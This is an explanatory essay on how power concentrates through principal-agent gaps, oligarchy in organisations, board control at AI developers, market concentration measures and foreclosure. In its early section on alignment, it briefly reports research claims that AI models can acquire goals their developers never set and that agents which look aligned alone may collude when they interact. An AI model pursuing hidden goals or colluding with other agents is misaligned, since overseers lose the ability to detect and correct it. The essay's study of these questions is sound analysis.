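# How power concentrates in organisations, markets and regulation, and what AI changes

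## What does it mean to call concentrated power an alignment failure?

Power concentrates when control over outcomes shifts to fewer people, whom the rest can no longer check or replace. Economists study this in markets, political scientists in states and parties, and lawyers in regulation. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want, has added terms that fit many of the same cases.

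Suppose a town appoints a safety inspector to check the boilers at a chemical works and to shut the plant if they are unsafe. The works pays her fee, has a say in whether she keeps the post, and supplies the pressure records she relies on. Nobody bribes her, but she is worse off each time she writes a strict report, and never for writing a lenient one. After some years she passes boilers that she would once have failed. The townspeople cannot tell, because the certificate looks the same whether or not the boiler is safe. When a few of them ask for a different inspector, the works objects that no one else knows the plant, and the council lets the matter drop.

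The town still has the formal authority to decide whether the plant may run, but the plant's managers now make that decision and the town can no longer check them. "Alignment pathology" is not a settled term, but it fits this situation. Here it means only a lasting gap between whom an institution or AI system is meant to serve and whom it serves, kept open by those who gain from it. This excludes simple mistakes, such as an inspector misreading a gauge, which a better gauge would fix. An inspectorate that can't afford to visit more than once in ten years also fails the town, but if nobody profits from the neglect or works to prolong it, the remedy is probably money. Great power alone doesn't qualify either. A fire chief commands everyone at a burning building but goes back to being an employee when the fire is out.

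### Why delegation leaves a gap

Economists would call the town the principal, the party on whose behalf something is done, and the inspector the agent, the party that does it. An agent can be a person, a firm or an AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) names Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 article on the theory of the firm as the classic paper on the subject. Under the common law's older definition, an agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. By that standard the inspector is arguably now the town's agent in name only, because the town no longer has control.

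One source of trouble is that the inspector's aims differ from the town's. The town wants safe boilers, but she also wants to keep her job. Unequal information causes at least as much trouble. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists three forms of it that economists distinguish, all of which can arise in the inspector's case. The town cannot tell a diligent candidate from a lax one before the appointment (adverse selection). It cannot watch whether she then enters the boiler house or signs the form in the car park (moral hazard). A neighbour who did see her sign it there may be unable to prove it to a court (non-verifiability).

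If the town could see everything the inspector sees, it could in theory write a contract that made honest inspection her best choice, whatever she privately wanted. And an inspector who cares only about safety will still pass a dangerous boiler if the works gives her false records. LaCroix concludes that, between humans, competing aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem, which depends on how incentives and information combine.

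Contracts also can't foresee every case. The town's contract may list the boilers but omit a storage tank the works builds two years later. Someone then has to decide whether the inspector's duty covers the tank, and whoever decides such questions holds a power the contract did not grant.

Writers on AI alignment have run into the same difficulty. Alignment is the degree to which an agent pursues what its principals want. Developers train an AI system on an objective function, a mathematical statement of what the system should achieve, and LaCroix argues that it is impossible to write one completely and correctly. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* compared this problem to that of writing a complete contract. In an example Kolt takes from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million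 on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must come back for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale.

### Where the parallel breaks down

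Unlike the textbook case, which has one principal, an institution has many, and they disagree. Townspeople who work at the plant may prefer a lenient inspector, while those who live beside it want a strict one. LaCroix allows for this in AI too, treating the choice of principals as a source of misalignment separate from objectives and information. A system can perform almost perfectly, with full transparency, and still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix uses predictive policing to show how these sources reinforce each other. Developers train the software on biased arrest records, the bias becomes hard to see, and the communities most affected are least able to correct the model.

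We can't say whether a system is aligned without specifying with whom. Alignment in the narrow sense can also make the wider problem worse, since an AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly would add to the owner's power over everyone else.

An institution's members also have aims of their own. LaCroix holds that an AI system does not, because its "values" are whatever objective its developers programmed, so a badly specified objective is enough on its own to cause trouble. By contrast, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that capable models can acquire internal goals that their developers never specified, which would make them more like the inspector. Either way, developers can at least try to retrain a model, whereas a town cannot directly change what its inspector wants and has to adjust her pay, her tenure and her access to the records.

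A group can behave badly even when each of its members behaves well. Pierucci and colleagues say that AI agents may each look aligned when tested alone and still drift into collusion when they interact. A department of honest inspectors can likewise leave records unchecked if each inspector assumes that a colleague has verified them.

### A three-part test

Where principals disagree, any group that loses an argument can claim that the institution is misaligned with it. Three questions make the charge harder to bring:

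1. Whom is the arrangement meant to serve? The answer comes from a statute, a charter, a contract or a public purpose, and not from the wishes of whoever is complaining.
2. Whom does it serve? This is a matter of evidence about who gains and who loses.
3. Can those whom it harms still correct it, by voting, suing, leaving, competing or replacing the people in charge, at a cost they can bear?

For concentrated power to be an alignment pathology, the first two answers must differ, the answer to the third question must be "no", and the beneficiaries must be helping to keep it "no". The first question is the weak point, because an industry that has written its own statute can cite it and seem to serve exactly whom the law intends. In such cases the judgement depends mostly on whether outsiders can still change the law.

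A firm may openly serve its owners, and the public accepts this on the understanding that competition makes pleasing buyers the way to profit. The test for an alignment failure therefore applies to the market rather than the firm. Suppose a seed company has 70% of its market because farmers get better harvests from its seed. Control over supply has become concentrated, but this is not an alignment failure, because buyers benefit, as they are meant to in a market, and any farmer who is unhappy with the seed can buy elsewhere next spring.

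Corteva, a pesticide maker, faced an accusation of the opposite kind. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, and ten states sued the company in 2022, alleging that its loyalty rebates to customers blocked generic rivals. In an invented example of how a rebate can do that, a distributor buys 100 drums a year at $100 each, and the brand pays back $10 on every drum as long as it supplies at least 80% of them. Buying everything from the brand costs $9,000. A generic maker can offer 30 drums. If the distributor takes them, it loses the rebate on the other 70 and pays $7,000 for those. The generic maker must therefore charge less than $2,000 for its 30 drums, or about $67 each, to save the distributor money, even though the brand's price after the rebate is $90. An equally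 efficient rival may be unable to sell at that price.

According to the FTC, a market meant to serve farmers was serving Corteva, and farmers could do little about it because the rebates influenced distributors' choices before any product reached a farm. Correction had to come from outside, and it took four years. The September 2026 settlement bars Corteva for ten years from making payments to a distributor on the condition that it buy more than half its needs of an active ingredient from Corteva. Ordinary volume discounts remain lawful. Because the case was settled, the FTC's accusation remains unproven.

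Disputes are often entirely about which of the two kinds of firm a company is. The FTC alleged that Facebook, now Meta, had kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) reports that the case reached trial in April 2025, thirteen years after the Instagram purchase, and that in November the judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove a monopoly. The agency appealed in January 2026. Whoever is right about Meta, a remedy that arrives more than a decade after the purchases is a weak answer to the third question.

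### Five forms

This kind of concentration takes at least five forms. Resource capture means gaining control of an input that others need and using it to keep or extend that control. An information monopoly exists when only one party knows about something others must act on, or decides what they can know about it. Collusion is coordination between supposed rivals that harms those their rivalry protects. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated parties divert regulation from the public interest to their own. Enforcement bias occurs when differences in conduct do not explain differences in how officials apply a rule.

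| Form | What the few control | Who loses | What normally corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource capture | An input, such as money, chips or access to customers | Rivals who need the input, and their customers | New suppliers; competition law |
| Information monopoly | What others can find out | People who must act on partial knowledge | Rival sources; audits; duties to disclose |
| Collusion | Prices or terms that rivals should set separately | Buyers, or workers where employers collude | A member who undercuts the rest; new entrants; prosecution |
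| Regulatory capture | The content of rules and the zeal behind them | The public that the rules should protect | Courts; legislatures; the press; opposing interests |
| Enforcement bias | On whom a rule falls | People whom officials single out, and those they leave unprotected | Appeals; published enforcement data |

Real cases mix these forms. The chemical works controls both the pressure records and the inspector's livelihood, so an information monopoly reinforces a small case of regulatory capture. The last column also shows that the gap can last because each form tends to weaken its own remedy. For example, rivals who might break a firm's hold on an input are short of that input, and an audit helps little when the audited firm supplies the documents.

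### Measuring concentration in a market

For markets there is a standard measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* always adds 2*ab* to the index, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. Here it adds 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Squaring the shares gives large firms more than proportional weight. Five equal firms give an index of 2,000. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the index approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it.

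*Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines, which the Department of Justice and the FTC issued, sets the current US thresholds. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The merger in the example clearly meets the HHI test but not the market-share test, because the companies' shares of 20% and 10% add up to exactly 30%. Companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further they exceed the thresholds.

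The thresholds of 1,800 and 100 date from 1982. The agencies raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010, then lowered them back to the 1982 levels in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A merger that raised a market's concentration from 2,050 to 2,200 would not have triggered the presumption under the 2010 guidelines, but would today.

The 2023 guidelines have remained in use through a change of administration. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to FTC staff, the agency's chairman told them to use the guidelines until the agencies adopt revisions (Ferguson, 2025). Chambers described the guidelines in July 2026 as still shaping merger review, and Mondaq still applied them in its survey of the third quarter. However, they do not bind courts, and the Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether judges would follow the agencies in treating market structure as significant in itself.

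The index omits much that matters for alignment. It does not show why a firm is big: a seed company that grows to 70% of the market raises the HHI by the same amount whether it sold better seed or shut out its rivals. It can also miss control over an input. If ten equal firms, with an HHI of 1,000, all buy one component from the same supplier, and that supplier buys one of the ten, the HHI of their market stays at 1,000, yet nine firms now depend on a competitor. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 5* covers this situation. The merged firm might refuse to supply its rivals, deliver late, lower the quality or worsen the terms, all of which the agencies call foreclosure. Fear of foreclosure may deter rivals from investing, even if it never happens. The merged firm may also learn its rivals' sales volumes and plans from their orders, and use this information to undercut those rivals or coordinate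 with them.

Such control can exist without a merger. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports an FTC settlement that requires Deere & Company to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its authorised dealers. Tractor makers' market shares would not show who can get those resources.

Makris and Lubinski, in an opinion article for ProMarket, go further and argue that competition policy focused on consumer prices overlooks the power of large platforms over information and infrastructure, including their power to set rules for their users. They concede that the same scale brings real innovation, which regulators should not give up for democratic gains supported by weak evidence.

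## How do a few people come to control an organisation meant to serve many?

Five people can direct a company, union or charity that has a million shareholders or members. A firm's market share does not show who makes its decisions. Sociologists have mostly studied control by a few in organisations that set out to be democratic, where the gap between purpose and practice is easiest to see.

### The iron law of oligarchy

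Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, was an active member of Germany's Social Democratic Party in the early 1900s. The party demanded democracy for the state, but a small group of officials ran the party itself, and Michels wanted to know why. In *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, he attributed this mostly to the needs of a large organisation rather than to ambitious leaders.

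Workers are weak on their own, so they organise. But ten thousand members can't meet in one hall and debate every question, so they must send delegates. At first they keep the delegates under tight control. One league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and its representative could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that anyone could learn to take over. Many early English unions chose delegates by rota or by lot.

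The work then gets harder, and delegates need to understand law and budgets and speak well in public. The party can no longer pick names at random, so it starts to train specialists. The German socialists had a school for officials in Berlin from 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour.

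The officials soon know far more than the members, who have to rely on summary reports. They decide how to word a motion and when to call the vote, and they control much of what members read. Michels describes party leaders who forced colleagues they suspected of rebellion to give up independent journals and publish only in official ones.

The rules still let members dismiss a leader at any time, but nobody is ready to replace him because everyone else was working an ordinary job while he led. Leaders can exploit this by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian chamber gave up their seats after falling out with the rank and file over a general strike. All but three won re-election, which strengthened their position. Michels's law is that organisation leads to oligarchy.

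Michels claims that a few people end up in control and that their aims drift away from those of the members. These are separate claims, and there is an alignment failure only if both are true, since members may be quite happy with a small group that does what they want. He argues the first claim in much more detail than the second.

He also concedes that members can replace one set of leaders with another when a rival group appears. He thinks this changes little, because the masses still don't govern. But choosing between rival leaders gives members a way to correct the ones they have, so the concession matters more than he allows. Most critics accept the pattern but object to calling it an "iron" law. Even Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) grants that large parties at least tend to come under the control of their professional officials.

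### A union that stayed competitive, and 683 wikis

*Union Democracy*, a 1956 book by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, offers a counterexample to the iron law of oligarchy. It studies the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Union democracy*, the union had two active political parties through the middle of the twentieth century. Members who were tired of a president could therefore turn to an opposition that had a replacement ready.

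The book traces this to the printers' way of life. Many worked at night, so they spent their free time with one another in clubs that the union's leaders did not run. There they heard news from sources other than the leadership and got practice in running an organisation. Local branches were older than the national union and guarded their independence. Printing also paid well, so an officer who lost an election could return to the trade without much hardship and had less reason to cling to office. Lipset recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1988) that the study could show how people with similar personal traits behaved differently in different surroundings.

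The researchers studied a single union, which they chose because it was unusual, so their study can't establish how common such conditions are. It does show that Michels's last step can fail. Leaders become impossible to remove when members lack their own channels of information and a credible alternative, and in some large organisations members have both.

*Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) examines many organisations at once by studying wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. From 76,473 wikis on one commercial host, Wikia, Shaw and Hill selected the 1% with the most contributors and excluded those with corrupt data. They followed the full editing history of the remaining 683 week by week up to April 2010. Wikis have administrators, who can delete pages and block users. If Michels is right, a growing wiki should become less likely to appoint new administrators,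 and existing administrators should do more of the rule-making and more often undo the work of experienced contributors.

All three predictions held. Wikis with about 2.7 times as many registered contributors had 19% lower odds of gaining a new administrator in a given week, after controls for activity and the number of existing administrators. On one wiki about Seattle, contributors kept arriving until 2010, but no new administrator joined after late 2005.

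The other two effects are small. Shaw and Hill report rises of 3% and 5% for every 1% of growth, but their regression coefficients (0.025 and 0.045, with both variables in logarithms) imply that a doubling of contributors goes with rises of only about 2% and 3%. They say that, for a typical wiki, these effects amount to fractions of an edit per week. Undoing an edit is also an uncertain sign that leaders have turned against members, because the administrator may have been right to undo it. The study is therefore much better evidence that a few people hold on to office than that they misuse it.

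The emergence of oligarchy in wikis also raises a problem for Michels's explanation. A wiki needs no meeting hall and can appoint any number of administrators at no material cost, so physical limits on meetings can't be the whole cause. Perhaps the early members saw no reason to share their position.

### Power without office

Michels thought leaders drew their power mainly from being indispensable. People who hold no office can also be indispensable, as the sociologist Michel Crozier found in French state tobacco factories in the 1950s. Breakdowns were the one thing managers could not schedule, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. These workers kept the repair instructions to themselves and had far more influence than their rank suggested.

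In 1971 David Hickson and colleagues turned cases like this into a general theory. A department gains power if it deals with an uncertainty that troubles everyone else, nobody else can easily do its job, and the rest of the organisation would soon stop without it. Bringing in outside mechanics would have weakened the maintenance workers without changing anyone's title.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organisation becomes responsive to outsiders who supply what it can't do without, especially if they are free to withhold it and there are few alternatives. If a charity gets 60% of its income from one donor, the staff will think about her wishes before they plan next year's work, even though she has no vote. If sixty donors each gave 1%, none of them would have that effect.

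This theory becomes circular if we call a group indispensable because it got its way, then use its indispensability to explain why it did. We need a separate measure of indispensability, such as how long the work would stop if the group left. Dependence also runs both ways. The mechanics needed their wages, so their power depended on which side could hold out longer.

### Boards and the executives they oversee

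A large company is meant to serve its many shareholders, who elect a board of directors to hire the chief executive and set his or her pay. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that US boards often fail to bargain hard on the shareholders' behalf. Directors usually stood for election unopposed, and a chief executive could influence who was nominated. A director risked losing a comfortable post by resisting a generous pay deal, but lost almost nothing by approving it, because the money came from the shareholders. The main limit on pay was public outrage, which gave companies a reason to pay executives in ways outsiders found hard to see, such as generous pensions.

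If they are right, pay should depend on the executive's power as well as on performance. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested part of this in 2001. They found that oil executives earned more when the world oil price rose, even though no executive controls that price. They also found that, across companies, such pay for luck was weaker where a large shareholder sat on the board.

The rival view is that companies pay the market price for talent. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th most talented US chief executive with the most talented would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%. But at a firm worth $500 billion that is $80 million, so a board may sensibly pay a lot more for a slightly better chief executive. On this account, pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003 because large firms became about six times as valuable. Carola Frydman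 and Raven Saks later found that this explanation fits poorly from the 1940s to the 1970s, when firms grew but executive pay barely moved.

Both forces are probably at work, and the size of a pay packet doesn't show how much each one matters. To understand who has control, it is more useful to ask who could dismiss the chief executive and what would happen if they tried.

### Who can remove whom at the AI companies

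The formal position at four AI developers is as follows.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can replace those people | Has anyone used this power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Yes: an earlier board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust, for a number of seats that grows to a majority; shareholders, for the rest | The trust has appointed directors; no removal is publicly known |
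| Meta | The company's board | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Not against him |
| xAI | The board of SpaceX, which owns it | Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX | Not against him |

OpenAI is the only one of the four whose board has tested its power over the chief executive. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled the whole organisation, and investors had no vote over it. On 17 November four of its six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computing power, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

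The directors had the legal right to do what they did, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff, just as a ruler can't govern without people who carry out orders. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact.

This doesn't prove the wrong side won. The board told staff and the public very little about its reasons, so employees may have sincerely thought the decision was a bad one. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But Associated Press' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that several witnesses at a trial this year, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness.

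In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that the non-profit foundation kept control and held a stake then worth $130 billion. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, but when the change took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been replacing themselves.

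Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. SFist reports that an antitrust question about OpenAI's fundraising with Microsoft remained open.

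The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he understood the full change only in 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Time limits like these make it hard to know when to sue an organisation that changes gradually. A person who sues at the first sign of change may have no harm to point to, but may be out of time if they wait until the harm is clear.

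Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, chose a different design. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Because the trustees don't profit from growth, they have less reason than ordinary investors to put it first. But they depend on the company for much of what they know about it, unless outside auditors check the information. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement how large. Nobody yet knows whether a dismissal that staff and investors opposed would last longer at Anthropic than it did at OpenAI.

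At Meta and xAI the founder's control is much simpler. Suppose a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, and those 14 carry ten votes each while the other 86 carry one. The founder has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, and can replace any director who opposes him. Zuckerberg's position is close to this. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed one vote per share at Meta's annual meetings, and his votes have defeated the proposals. Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX through a similar class of shares.

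Defenders of such arrangements say that founders can make long-term bets that impatient investors would block, and that shareholders knew the terms when they bought. But another opinion article in ProMarket, by a writer at the Roosevelt Institute, argues that founders' interests differ from those of other owners. Zuckerberg has 96% of his wealth in Meta, so he gains a great deal if Meta weakens its rivals. An investor who owns a little of every company may lose as much on the rivals as she gains on Meta. The article also reports that 27 of 28 billionaire-owned companies had some lasting protection from competition. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because owning a well-protected company is one of the main ways to become a billionaire.

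A dissatisfied Meta shareholder can sell, but people affected by the company's AI systems have no shares to sell and no vote on its board. Their protection has to come from competition or the law.

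## How does a lead in money, chips or customers become lasting control of a market?

Competition protects people only while they have alternatives. If rivals can overtake a leading firm next year, its lead does little lasting harm. A lead becomes a problem when it helps the firm stay ahead. Economists call this increasing returns. W. Brian Arthur, who did much to revive the idea in the 1980s, modelled it with urns.

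### Arthur's urn

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. The balls stand for customers, and each new customer chooses a brand with a probability equal to that brand's current share.

The chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each, so all three results are equally likely. All possible results remain equally likely however long the game lasts. After 1,000 draws, the urn is as likely to contain one red ball as 501.

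Yet the share of red balls in any one urn settles down. If the first three draws are red, four of the five balls are red, and 80% is then the best forecast of red's final share. Red is no better than blue, so its lead is due only to luck, and nobody could have predicted the final split at the start. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so hardly anything can change the split.

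Now suppose a colour's weight in the draw grows faster than its share, say with the square of its number of balls. With four reds and one blue, the chance of drawing red rises from 80% to 16/17, or 94%. Eventually one colour always takes over, and the other is never drawn again. In about 54% of such urns, the same colour is drawn every time from the start. If the weight grows more slowly than the share, the urn drifts back towards half and half.

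Real markets differ from the urn because customers can leave, new firms can enter, and a better product may win despite a bad start. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was only weak evidence that any rival layout was better than the QWERTY keyboard, the best-known supposed case of lock-in. For a real market, we therefore need to know how strongly a firm's size attracts the next customer and how hard it is for existing customers to switch.

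### High fixed costs

Suppose two firms have each spent $1 billion training similar AI models, and each customer costs $10 a year to serve. In the first year, the average cost per customer is $20 for the firm with 100 million customers and $110 for the firm with 10 million. If both charge $30 a year, the larger firm makes $1 billion, which it can spend on a better model, while the smaller one loses $800 million.

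In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) find this pattern of costs in foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. They cite one estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that such spending had roughly tripled every year. If that trend held, the computing power for its 2026 equivalent would cost about $3.8 billion. A developer can also spread the cost over many markets, because the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice.

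High fixed costs don't guarantee that the leader wins. When two firms sell nearly the same thing, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought that AI prices in 2024 were close to it. Buyers benefit, but nothing is left to pay for training. A developer can then continue only if investors or a profitable parent company keep funding it, so who wins depends partly on whose funding lasts longest.

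Elon Musk's xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the market was to anyone willing to spend enough. But few people can spend that much, and most of the others who could were already in the market.

### Has the wider economy become more concentrated?

A firm with high fixed costs has to charge more than its running costs or it will go bust. High prices relative to running costs are therefore weak evidence of market power, which is one reason economists disagree about the figures for the whole economy.

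Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger published the most influential estimate in 2020. They measured the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), from company accounts:

markup = *θ* × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs)

Here *θ* is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of inputs it can easily vary, such as materials. If *θ* is 0.85, a firm with sales of $100 and variable costs of $70 has a markup of 0.85 × 100 ÷ 70 = 1.21, so its price is 21% above marginal cost. If its variable costs fall to $53, the markup rises to 1.60. De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average markup of listed US firms rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Most of the rise came from firms whose markups were already high.

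The result depends heavily on which costs count as variable. If a firm replaces clerks with software, its accounts may show lower variable costs and higher overheads, so its measured markup rises even if its prices don't. James Traina found in 2018 that most of the increase in markups disappears when overheads are included in variable costs. De Loecker and colleagues point out that average profits also rose, from 1% to 8% of sales, which higher overheads alone would not explain.

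David Autor and colleagues offered a more favourable reading, also in 2020. They found that sales had become more concentrated in most US sectors since the early 1980s as business moved to a few highly productive "superstar" firms. If customers moved because these firms were better, the market was working as it should. But Gustavo Grullon and colleagues found rising concentration in over three-quarters of US industries after the late 1990s, with higher margins and no gain in efficiency.

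Results also depend on where a study draws the market's boundaries. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites one study in which national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. For example, when a national chain opens beside a town's only hardware shop, the chain's national share rises, but the town now has two shops instead of one. Another study Akimitsu cites drew markets narrowly, as a competition authority would, and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019.

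Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann estimate that the largest 1% of US corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Concentration rose for most of the century, under both strict and lax competition policy, and it rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Those industries also grew faster. This suggests that economies of scale explain the rise better than weak enforcement since 1980 does. But the shares held by the largest 1% are calculated across all industries, so they don't measure control of any one market, and many of these corporations compete fiercely with one another.

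In an essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Mordecai Kurz argues that races to develop technology leave one or a few winners, who then protect themselves with patents and by buying rivals. He puts monopoly profits at 31% of corporate income at their height in the first Gilded Age (1870–1914) and about 25% since 1981. He counts only tangible assets such as buildings and machines as capital, so some of what he calls monopoly profit may be a return on past research. His figures also show that market power can fall a long way, which he credits to the reforms of the Progressive Era and the New Deal.

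The evidence that large firms have grown in importance is strong, but the evidence that they have harmed their customers is mixed and varies by industry.

### Network effects and learning from use

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Five telephones can connect 10 pairs of people, and ten can connect 45. A new network with better sound but only five subscribers is nearly useless to someone whose friends all use the old one.

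Chatbots have little network effect, because a neighbour's subscription doesn't improve anyone else's answers. The effect is stronger in the tools around the models. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's system, CUDA, and each new program written for CUDA makes it harder to switch to another company's chips. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, notes that France's competition authority has voiced concern about this dependence. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, also has a network effect, because developers go there for the models and companies publish models there to reach the developers.

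Learning from use can have a similar result. A firm with more users sees more of its model's mistakes, corrects them and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop, often called a data flywheel, at different strengths. When the loop is strong enough, a market of several competing firms tips to a single winner, as the urn does when pull grows faster than share. The loop's strength is assumed rather than measured, so the simulation can't show whether real AI markets are past the tipping point.

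A lead based on user data may not last. Developers increasingly train on text generated by other models, which replaces user data with computing power. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that such text would make up about 70% of the training data for GPT-5. Competitors can also gain part of what a leading model has learned by training their own model on its answers, a practice called distillation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

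However, some data is getting harder to obtain. Korinek and Vipra report that 79% of US news sites in one study blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Newcomers probably face more of these barriers than firms that gathered their text earlier. Big technology companies also hold emails, photos and search records that nobody else can use.

### Foreclosure

The mechanisms so far can operate without anyone meaning to harm a rival, but foreclosure, which can cut rivals off from inputs or customers, is usually deliberate. A firm can pay for access to customers, as Google did when it paid to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers.

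Refusing to sell to a rival costs a supplier money, so it is profitable only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the supplier. Suppose the supplier earns $10 on each unit it sells to the rival and $40 on each unit of its own finished product. Cutting the rival off loses $10 on every unit but gains $40 for each customer who switches, so more than a quarter of them must switch for the refusal to be profitable. Few will switch if the rival can easily buy the input elsewhere.

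Sceptics from the Chicago school of economics argued that a monopoly supplier has no need to shut anyone out, because it can already take all the profit by charging a high price for its input. Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole answered that the supplier may be unable to collect that profit. If it sells a manufacturer a licence at a price that assumes no competitors, it can then earn more by licensing a second manufacturer. The first manufacturer foresees this and won't pay the full price. But if the supplier owns a manufacturer, it has a good reason to refuse the second licence, which would create competition for its own business. Buying one customer and turning away the rest can therefore restore the monopoly profit.

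AI developers have formed many ties with their suppliers that could work this way. The FTC's staff studied three partnerships in a January 2025 report: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions, and the developers had to spend much of that money on their partners' cloud services. Some cloud partners also received confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for developers to switch partners and could leave others short of computing power, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

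Firms can also try to deny rivals funding. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to fund its competitors. If this was an attempt to shut rivals out, it didn't last, because Nvidia has since backed Anthropic.

**Cursor** is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the tool's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would provide no new models for Cursor and would stop supplying its existing ones, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms, and cited a broken contract at Twitter and the distillation at xAI. This reason may well be sincere, but OpenAI also had a commercial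 motive because it sells its own coding tool.

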